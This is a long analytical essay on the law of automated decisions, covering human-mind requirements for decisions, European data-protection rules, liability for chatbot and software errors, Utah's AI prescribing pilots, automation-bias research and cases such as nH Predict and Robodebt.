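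There is also a technical explanation, which is that officials handle refusals because refusals require interpretation. Software can grant a request that meets a list of clear conditions, but the requests that fail include both bad ones and good ones that nobody foresaw, and someone has to tell them apart. This is a good reason for the practice, but it doesn't explain the whole rule, since an official must refuse even the requests that plainly fail. Finnish Customs also keeps automation away from sanctions, while Austria's new law does not.

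Someone who cares only about the quality of decisions could object that wrongful approvals also do harm. If software grants refunds too easily, other taxpayers bear the cost, and none of them will ask for a review. Finnish Customs partly addresses this objection by selecting some cases for manual processing, either at random or because they seem risky.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. Pintarich owed tax, plus interest for paying late, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. He received a letter saying he could pay about A$839,000, including the interest, by the end of January 2015. He paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. An official had typed some details into a template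 system, which produced the letter, and had not seen it before it went out.

Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally consists of a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had concluded that the interest should be waived, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

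Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that automated systems already make many decisions without a human mental process at each step, and that the law's idea of a decision has to change to reflect this. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an authority could disown something it had issued in the form of a decision because nobody had meant it.

The dissent is more persuasive about what people need from the law. Requiring a decision to involve a mind let the tax office avoid being bound by its own letter, even though the requirement sounds like a protection for citizens. An office should be able to correct a misprint, as the majority's rule allows, but it could do so under rules about mistakes, without denying that it had made a decision. Australian statutes can also avoid the problem. The Migration Act, for instance, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain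 decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own.

German lawyers have argued since the 1950s about whether an official decision must express a human will. Ludwigs and Velling think officials exercise their will when they hand a procedure over to a machine, and that this is enough to make the results the authority's own. No act of will is needed for permits that count as granted when the authority doesn't respond by the deadline. The German government plans to make such permits the general rule, according to its *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026).

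Austria's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 1987. According to notes from Parlament Österreich, it held that people must be able to tell which authority a decision belongs to, and that this authority must have a "determining influence" over the automated process. The constitution does not require the decision to originate in a particular person's mind. Learning systems make the condition of determining influence harder to meet because an authority may be unable to predict their results. The notes therefore call for a documented test phase and say that a system should not normally keep changing how it decides once it is in use.

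The Austrian court's approach seems the best of these. It keeps somebody in control of what the state does, which was the valuable part of requiring a mind, and it gives the authority no excuse when the machine makes a mistake.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the most widely applied rule in Europe, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not depend on whether the decision involves discretion or interpretation. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for human intervention, state their point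 of view and contest the result. Adams-Prassl judged this kind of right to a human decision a failure.

Whether Article 22 covers a decision depends on the decision's effect and the part people play in making it. The article covers an automated tax assessment, even though the assessment is only arithmetic, because the employee has to pay. It probably would not cover a program that chose the winner of a poetry competition with no prize, although judging poems takes a lot of interpretation.

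The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 shows how hard it is to identify what part people play in a decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low credit score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would not count as making the decision and the bank would be unable to explain the score.

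Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call the ruling's aim commendable but repeat a critic's worry that it may weaken protection. The test used to be whether a person had taken part in the decision, but now it is how much the score influenced the decision, which an applicant can rarely prove. The worry is reasonable, but the old test was easy to evade because a bank could comply by having a clerk confirm every score. The new test is better despite its uncertainty, because it concerns the score's actual influence and a token reviewer is not enough to satisfy it.

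Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the European Union but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally fully automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on specially protected data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. An English council could therefore find it harder to automate Maria's hardship claim than her neighbour Colin's because hers mentions her father's illness, regardless of how much interpretation either claim needs.

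The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. A new regulation could therefore make a clerk's involvement legally meaningful even though the clerk does the same work and contributes no more to the decision. This makes meaningful involvement, in the legal sense, a clear example of a conventional feature.

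### Rules for courts

Courts have reserved more decisions for people than government offices have. Italy's 2025 AI law leaves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and making the ruling. In India, a July 2025 Kerala High Court policy forbids district courts to use AI to arrive at findings, relief, orders or judgments, because judges bear full responsibility for them. The policy allows approved AI tools for work such as translation if a qualified person checks the result.

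France has had a rule of this kind since 1978. Under its data protection law, an administrative or private decision that assessed someone's behaviour could not rest *solely* on an automated profile of their personality, while a court's decision could not rest on one at all. The rule for courts therefore limits a profile's influence on judges as well as preventing it from replacing them. It is strict enough to cast doubt on a judge's use of a computed reoffending score, even if the judge writes the whole decision.

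Yet courts automate some legal acts. A German creditor can apply for a payment order, which a court's computers may issue without anyone examining whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects, the claim can go to a judge. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can eventually enforce it. A judge's involvement therefore depends on whether the debtor objects, even though some of these debts would raise difficult questions of interpretation if disputed.

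### What recurs and what varies

*Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compares eleven legal systems and finds that most neither define automated decisions nor have a general law permitting them. They nevertheless tend towards the same safeguards: openness about the use of automation, a chance to take part, reasons for decisions, a record of how the system reached its result, and human oversight. China's data protection law, for example, has a provision much like Article 22. The United States is an exception. It has no general federal statute on automated decisions and relies on presidential orders and agency guidance, which change with the administration.

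The most stable legal requirement for automated decisions is that people can take their case to a human. It appears in the GDPR and in the British Act that replaced Article 22, and Finnish law applies it whenever an automated decision goes against someone. An Austrian bill makes it especially strong. Under Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, someone who receives an automated administrative decision can object within two weeks. The objection cancels the decision, and the authority may not automate its replacement. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* adds that people need not give a reason. An earlier draft also let them opt out at the start, but the bill omitted this.

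The laws differ most in how they treat discretion. Section 35a excludes discretionary decisions from automation, the laws of Bavaria and Sweden don't mention discretion, and in Austria discretion does not by itself prevent automation. Spain's regions also differ. Ferrari Zumbini notes that Aragon prohibits automated decisions that require subjective criteria, whereas Galicia's law encourages public bodies to use algorithms. Aragon's rule is unusual and comes closest to reserving interpretive decisions for people.

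Countries also differ over whether a particular person must be responsible for each decision. Italy's law allows public bodies to use AI only to support a person, who "remains solely responsible" for the result. Swedish law treats automated decisions as an ordinary way for an authority to act. The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because the Italian rule concerns AI and the Swedish one also covers simple programs. But both countries are bound by the GDPR and have functioning administrations.

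A philosopher who thinks discretion needs a human mind could say that Sweden and Austria are mistaken, and a survey of statutes cannot refute that. But the survey is evidence against the weaker claim that everyone who runs an administration eventually concludes that discretion needs one. Lawmakers agree much more about what to offer a person who objects to a decision than about which tasks a machine may perform. The main exception is judgments in disputed court cases, where the rules are based at least as much on the judge's responsibility as on doubt about whether a machine could interpret the law.

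## Who pays and who answers when a machine decides

Lawmakers often reserve a decision for a person so that somebody will be responsible for it. But people and companies are already liable for many things they didn't decide, such as their employees' carelessness. If they can be liable for a machine's decisions in the same way, the need for someone to pay is no reason to have a person decide. However, money may not be enough for some victims, who also want someone to blame.

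### A chatbot's mistake

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare after booking, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Employees later told him the airline did not allow this. He took his claim to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

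Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The law firm Lerners quotes the tribunal as saying this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called the argument remarkable. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq reports that he received $650.88, essentially the difference between the fare he paid and the bereavement fare.

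Air Canada therefore had to compensate Moffatt for what its chatbot had told him, but the tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a binding decision for the airline. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly misinformed him and he had lost money by relying on the information, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot had a mind. This partly explains why he did better than Pintarich, who could not rely on the Australian tax office's letter because no official had reached a decision.

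Other courts need not follow a small claims tribunal's ruling. The more important limit for automation is that Moffatt had to show that the airline was at fault. He might have lost if Air Canada had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the mistake had been too rare for a reasonable company to catch.

### Software as a product

Under product liability laws such as the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if it was not at fault. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

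A manufacturer that still controls a product can also be liable for a defect that appears later, for example because of an update. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. This partly answers Matthias's worry that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, since the manufacturer may have to pay for behaviour it did not foresee.

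But a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so not every mistake is a defect. A cancer program that misses one tumour in a thousand might meet that standard, and the patient whose tumour it missed would then get nothing from the manufacturer.

Victims may also struggle to prove how a complex system injured them. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* points out that courts must presume a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption.

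The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. It would not have helped Moffatt, and a similar law in England would not help Maria if software wrongly refused her hardship claim.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and link a company's fault to what its system did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend largely on national law.

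### Making the organisation liable

Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, asks what a company must do to avoid being at fault when its staff and AI systems make decisions together. Mayrhofer focuses on the company because victims can identify it more easily than the individual employee, and because it can usually afford to pay.

Under German law, a company is generally liable for what its assistants do only if the company itself was at fault, whereas French law is stricter. A German company must carefully choose, instruct and supervise its employees, and Mayrhofer argues that in principle it has the same duties towards its AI systems. It must also coordinate its employees and AI systems. A bank that buys a good program and hires a competent clerk could still be at fault for how it combined them if it should have known that the clerk would trust the program too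 much or ignore it when it was right.

German courts require only precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable". Mayrhofer wants judges to use findings from psychology and economics to decide which precautions meet this standard when people work with AI. The proposal deals sensibly with mistakes that nobody can trace to the clerk or the program, because the company is responsible for the whole arrangement. However, the victim gets no compensation if the company took every reasonable precaution.

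Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that having a human in the loop can shield the company that made the system from liability. American manufacturers have long defended themselves against lawsuits by blaming the user, and they can do so more often if the user was supposed to supervise the product. In a minority of states, an injured person who was even partly at fault recovers nothing. A company could therefore tell customers to supervise an AI system they cannot understand, then use their failure to supervise it as a defence.

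Tschider would shift liability to "humans outside the loop", the people who choose the data and design, train and test the system. A statute would set duties for this work and let injured people sue to enforce them. One advantage is that a company would no longer gain legal protection by adding a person who makes nobody safer. It would have a reason to add one only if that person prevented enough harm to be worth the cost.

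### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, protecting the system and the company behind it.

Htin's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Htin thinks the job itself was partly to blame, because people who passively watch a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying attention.

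The driver could have watched the road and deserved some blame, so this is only partly a case of a moral crumple zone. But the driver had not designed the software or decided that a bored human would be an adequate safeguard.

Social workers who use software to assess risks to children may be in a worse position. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it turns out to discriminate. Htin concludes that a company should count as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work so that a person can do it. This would be fairer than blaming the social worker, though a court would still have to decide how much help from the company was enough.

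### Who is liable for an acne prescription

Utah's acne pilot shows how liability might change as doctors become less involved in a decision. HealthDay reports that doctors approve prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients, review them weekly for the next 400, and then check at least 10% of them monthly.

The physician's licence and the patient's right to sue for malpractice stay in place throughout. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. The state takes on little of the risk, at least in a related pilot in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system, and requires it to protect the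 state bodies that signed the agreement from claims over its work.

Suppose the acne software chooses a gel for a patient who has reported an allergy to it. If the patient is one of the first 100, two physicians have approved the prescription. The patient can sue the physicians for missing the allergy and the company for faulty software. Blaming the physicians is also fair, provided they had the patient's history and enough time to read it.

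If the patient is number 300, the reaction may come on Wednesday and the physician's review on Friday. No physician could have caught the mistake in time. A negligence claim against the physician would have to allege poor supervision, for instance that the previous week's review had revealed the same fault and the physician had let the software keep running. The claim against the company would be much the same as before.

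For patient number 2,000, there is up to a 90% chance that no physician will look at the prescription in a monthly check. The physician named on the prescription may still have done everything the pilot requires. In that case, the company is the more natural defendant because it built the software and profits from it.

No court has yet confirmed this division, mostly because nobody has asked one to. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems. Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello, discussing Doctronic's pilot in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), says it is unclear whether the company behind the software has the same responsibility. The patient can pursue both the physician and the company at every stage, but nobody knows how a court would divide the damages between them.

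Doctors can get into trouble over care they took no part in. Becker's ASC's *Physician fined $25K for supervising NP who called herself 'doctor'* describes Anika Moore, a California physician who agreed to supervise a nurse practitioner while living in Massachusetts. Investigators alleged that Moore never reviewed any of the nurse's patient records. Moore agreed to pay $25,000 without admitting fault. A physician overseeing the acne software who never looked at its prescriptions would be in a similar position, but one who carefully checked the required tenth of them would not.

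The campaign group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that clinicians remain subject to professional liability while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The Center for Data Innovation argues that companies can "close the accountability loop" with malpractice insurance that covers the AI's own clinical outputs. Doctronic has such a policy, according to Fortune (2026). The insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be compensated, but it doesn't resolve Public Citizen's objection, because the physician's licence may still be at risk.

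The physician of record could therefore end up in a moral crumple zone by the last stage if they only lend the company a name and a licence number. A physician who sets the software's protocol, sees its errors and can switch it off has enough control to answer for it.

### Whether prescribing needs a doctor by nature

The pharmacist supplies the same gel to patients 100 and 101, so a doctor's approval of each prescription seems to be a matter of convention. Utah treats that approval as a safeguard the state can relax once the software has performed well enough.

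Whether the safeguard is worth having depends on the risk. American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that a physician's check costs $5 and that one unchecked acne prescription in 1,000 causes a rash costing $1,000. The expected loss is $1 per prescription, so even a perfect check would cost five times as much as it saved. Now suppose that the medicine can cause birth defects and that one unchecked prescription in 1,000 leads to a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000, and leaving out a $5 check that would prevent most of it would be reckless.

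Both cases involve prescribing, but only the second needs the doctor. The real pilot follows a similar pattern. Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review* reports that the pilot excludes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. In the Doctronic pilot, each group of medicines moves to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in that group. Utah's AI office says it demands more evidence as the risk rises, but that "nothing is excluded forever".

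The pilot's limits may well change. It currently excludes minors, but Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 if the data support it. Some of the medicines on Nolla's list are already available without a prescription.

Many doctors think Utah is moving too fast. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), arguing that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and the pilot therefore met the standard of care. That was a fair answer at the time, but it doesn't support the later phases, when the software will send out renewals before a physician sees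 them. The state will then have to show that the software is safe enough without that review.

The pilot separately requires a physician's name on the prescription at every stage. A bill in Congress would make that unnecessary by letting an AI system itself qualify as a "practitioner" if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it, according to MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs*. The House sent the bill to a committee in January 2025. Its wording shows how easily a legislature could redefine who counts as a prescriber, but a new definition would not settle whom a patient should blame for a bad prescription.

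### What money can replace

A solvent company, a good insurance policy or a compensation fund can provide any payment that a human decider could.

Insurance can also replace some of the deterrence. Htin points out that insurers charge more for riskier products, so a company has a reason to adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves in premiums. Insurers also see claims against many companies and may notice a pattern that each company would miss or hide. But premiums deter carelessness only if insurers can estimate the risk. Mello notes that few such claims have appeared, which suggests that insurers still have little data. A company that pays the same premium however its software performs has less reason to be careful.

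Insurance does not transfer blame. When an insurer pays for a surgeon's mistake, people still blame the surgeon. A payment is not an apology either, and many settlements state that the company admits no fault, which is nearly the opposite of an apology.

Shutting down software can do part of what professional discipline does. A medical board can suspend a doctor to protect future patients, and Utah can protect them from bad software by ending its pilot at any time and for any reason. But suspending a doctor also condemns a breach of professional duty. Switching off software does not condemn anyone because, as Public Citizen notes, software holds no medical licence and does not take on a doctor's ethical duties.

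Criminal punishment is the hardest form of liability to replace. Courts can fine a company but can't imprison it, and an insurer can't serve a customer's prison sentence. Uber's settlement could compensate the victim's family without determining whether anyone deserved punishment, so it could not close what Danaher calls the retribution gap.

None of this requires a person to make each decision. Suppose an executive reads repeated reports that the acne software fails to account for allergies, but keeps it running to save money. Patients could rightly blame that executive and demand an apology, and prosecutors might have a case, even though the executive never chose a cream for anyone.

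## What human reviewers add in practice

Lawmakers who require a person to check a machine's decisions usually assume that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI. Green (2021) examined 41 policies of this kind. Some restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, some stressed that officials could depart from its advice, and others required meaningful human input.

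Green found two flaws in these policies. The evidence suggested that people could not do the checking the policies relied on. The policies also made faulty algorithms look safe, which helped agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms caused. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight will work, and then win public approval before adopting it.

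### Catching a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, and a hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong so often. A better product would make fewer mistakes, but radiologists might also trust it more.

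Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they reversed their answer to follow the advice only 67 times. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make harmful reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9% or less in both groups.

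Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version gave answers with planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose version did not.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce automation bias in 72 physicians with AI training. They planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of its answer in each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But three other language models produced the ratings, so the physicians caught more errors partly because of automated help in finding them.

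Warnings may also reduce bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts decided mock parole cases. They decided more fairly with AI advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias than they did alone. The researchers had generated the charts at random, so they may have worked mainly by making people more careful.

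Many of these experiments may overstate automation bias in real offices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used people with no stake in the task or no experience of it, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker among experts doing their own work.

Real offices can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the AI in ways that a laboratory does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when this took extra effort. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises a similar concern about Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. Caseworkers who depart from its recommendation may have to write a report, which quality-assurance staff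 check.

### People who overrule the machine

A reviewer who disagrees with the machine may also be wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

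Algorithmic advice can also change how much judges risk by making a mistake. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the consequences of mistakes for the judges, who could presumably point to the advice if a released defendant reoffended. If so, the algorithm weakened the accountability that a human judge is supposed to provide.

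The best evidence that people add something comes from American child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which teams of social workers had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a report about a family. For some families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that used past records to predict how likely the child was to enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in those families, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

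The workers did not simply follow the score. The score seems to have saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They had to estimate this because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide by itself.

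Reviewers who act independently of the machine don't always get such good results. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found from transcripts that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026), employment caseworkers received predictions of how long people would stay out of work. The caseworkers changed whom they helped, but not in the way the designers intended.

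### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Whether a reviewer has failed depends on what the reviewer was there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers rarely specify this, and distinguish nine possible roles. A person may correct the system's errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, or protect the dignity of those it affects. A person may also bear liability, slow the system down, or connect it with its users. The last two roles are to show that something has been done about automation and to keep a human in a job.

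Crootof and colleagues illustrate error correction with MIDAS, which Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged those who failed to reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, and that 44% of those a person had reviewed were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap may not be entirely due to the reviewers.

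### Three arrangements and their failures

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements for human involvement by how much the person can change. It treats the person as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an outside source that a program can question and whose answers it can use.

In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only stop the machine or let it finish, as when a driver accepts or ignores a suggested route. In *endpoint action*, the person answers one real question at the end, and that answer is the result, as when a driver picks one of several routes. In *involved interaction*, there is no fixed limit on the number of questions, and each answer can affect what the machine does next. For example, a driver might say only that they want to visit a sibling, and after some discussion the program might suggest the train.

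Under this scheme, a physician who can only approve or reject an acne prescription would count as a trivial monitor. Baum and Laux would call the same physician a gate. "Trivial" is a technical term here and doesn't mean unimportant, because rejecting a dangerous prescription matters a great deal to the patient.

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface between human and machine, the human, and outside circumstances such as bad laws. Several kinds of failure occurred together in the Notre-Dame fire of 2019. The alarm system showed an employee that there was a fire but not exactly where. The employee, on his third day in the job, sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. A more specific message or better training might have prevented the mistake, though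 an investigator could call it human error.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to notice a problem, but they acknowledge that after a long exchange it may be impossible to tell whether the human or the machine caused a mistake. A legislature that favors involved interaction to improve decisions may therefore make it harder to assign blame.

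### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to the outcomes. Where a machine makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, the human share is

*Resp(Z)* = *H(Z|Y)* / *H(Z)*.

*Z* is the final decision and *Y* is the machine's recommendation. The entropy of the decision, *H(Z)* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures in bits how hard the decision is to predict, where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome. *H(Z|Y)* is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. The share is 0 if the person always follows the machine, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the decision is unrelated to the recommendation.

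Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a tumour. Software reads their scans, and a doctor who has examined the patients but not the scans decides who needs a biopsy. Douer and Meyer measure the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones by *d′*, the number of standard deviations between the average reading for the sick and the average for the healthy. Suppose also that *d′* is 2.2 for the software and 1 for the doctor, and that both treat a missed tumour as one and a half times as bad as a needless biopsy.

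The software alone would flag 149 of the tumours and 49 healthy patients, while the doctor alone would find only 63 tumours and send 55 healthy patients for a biopsy. A rational doctor who knows this will usually follow the software. In the model, 187 of the 198 flagged patients would get a biopsy, as would 4 of the other 802.

In total, 191 of the 1,000 patients have a biopsy, so *H(Z)* is about 0.70 bits. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.31 bits for a flagged patient and 0.045 for an unflagged one. Weighting these by the size of each group gives

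*H(Z|Y)* ≈ 0.198 × 0.31 + 0.802 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10.

The human share is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. The doctor overrules the software 15 times, which reduces total mistakes only from 100 to 96.

Douer and Meyer find that the share is between about 40% and 80% when the human and the machine are equally able, and falls below 20% once the machine's *d′* is more than twice the human's. Better machines therefore leave less for a reviewer to add, even if the reviewer is attentive and has the final say. This result expresses mathematically the pressure to defer that Engin and colleagues describe. The share is the same whether the person must approve each action or can only veto it, because the model ignores time and assumes that the person always makes a considered choice, but real reviewers may be too slow to use a veto.

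The share alone doesn't prove whether a reviewer is useful. A doctor who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. The share can also rise because the person values the outcomes differently from the machine's designers. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, a large difference in values raised the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, although the machine was three times as good as the person at telling cases apart. This matters for interpretive decisions, where an officer may be no better than the software at finding facts but may have a different view of what counts as exceptional.

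### nH Predict and the nursing homes

In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing-home care after 19 days of therapy. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year, until he died.

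Case managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, followed each patient's progress, and doctors signed off on refusals. But the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the program's estimate, and later within 1%, and that employees who strayed too far risked discipline or dismissal. If this is right, the company treated disagreement with the program as a fault in the reviewer.

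The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The overturn rate doesn't measure how often nH Predict was wrong overall, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. If so few patients appealed, appeals probably could not have made up for weak review. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict was only a guide and that doctors made coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

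In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling didn't settle whether the allegations were true, but it shows that a promise of human judgement can be a contract term, which an insurer may break even if a doctor signs every form.

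### Robodebt

Australian officials used to investigate mismatches between tax records and the income that benefit recipients reported, for instance by contacting employers. From 2016, the government's Robodebt scheme left most of this work to software, which asked recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they did not, the software could spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a debt. Checks rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

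Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would assign them A$1,000 of income for every fortnight on benefits, when they had truthfully reported none. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so the average could not prove a debt.

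In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that government lawyers had warned about averaging as early as 2014.

Putting an official back at the end of the process would not have been enough, because an official told to average the income would have reached the same unlawful figure. One who had to ring the employer would probably have seen the mistake. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals did see it, and from 2017 they ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. They had interpreted the law correctly but had no power over the system, and the department accepted their rulings in those cases while continuing to average income for everyone else.

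### Which aims survive weak review

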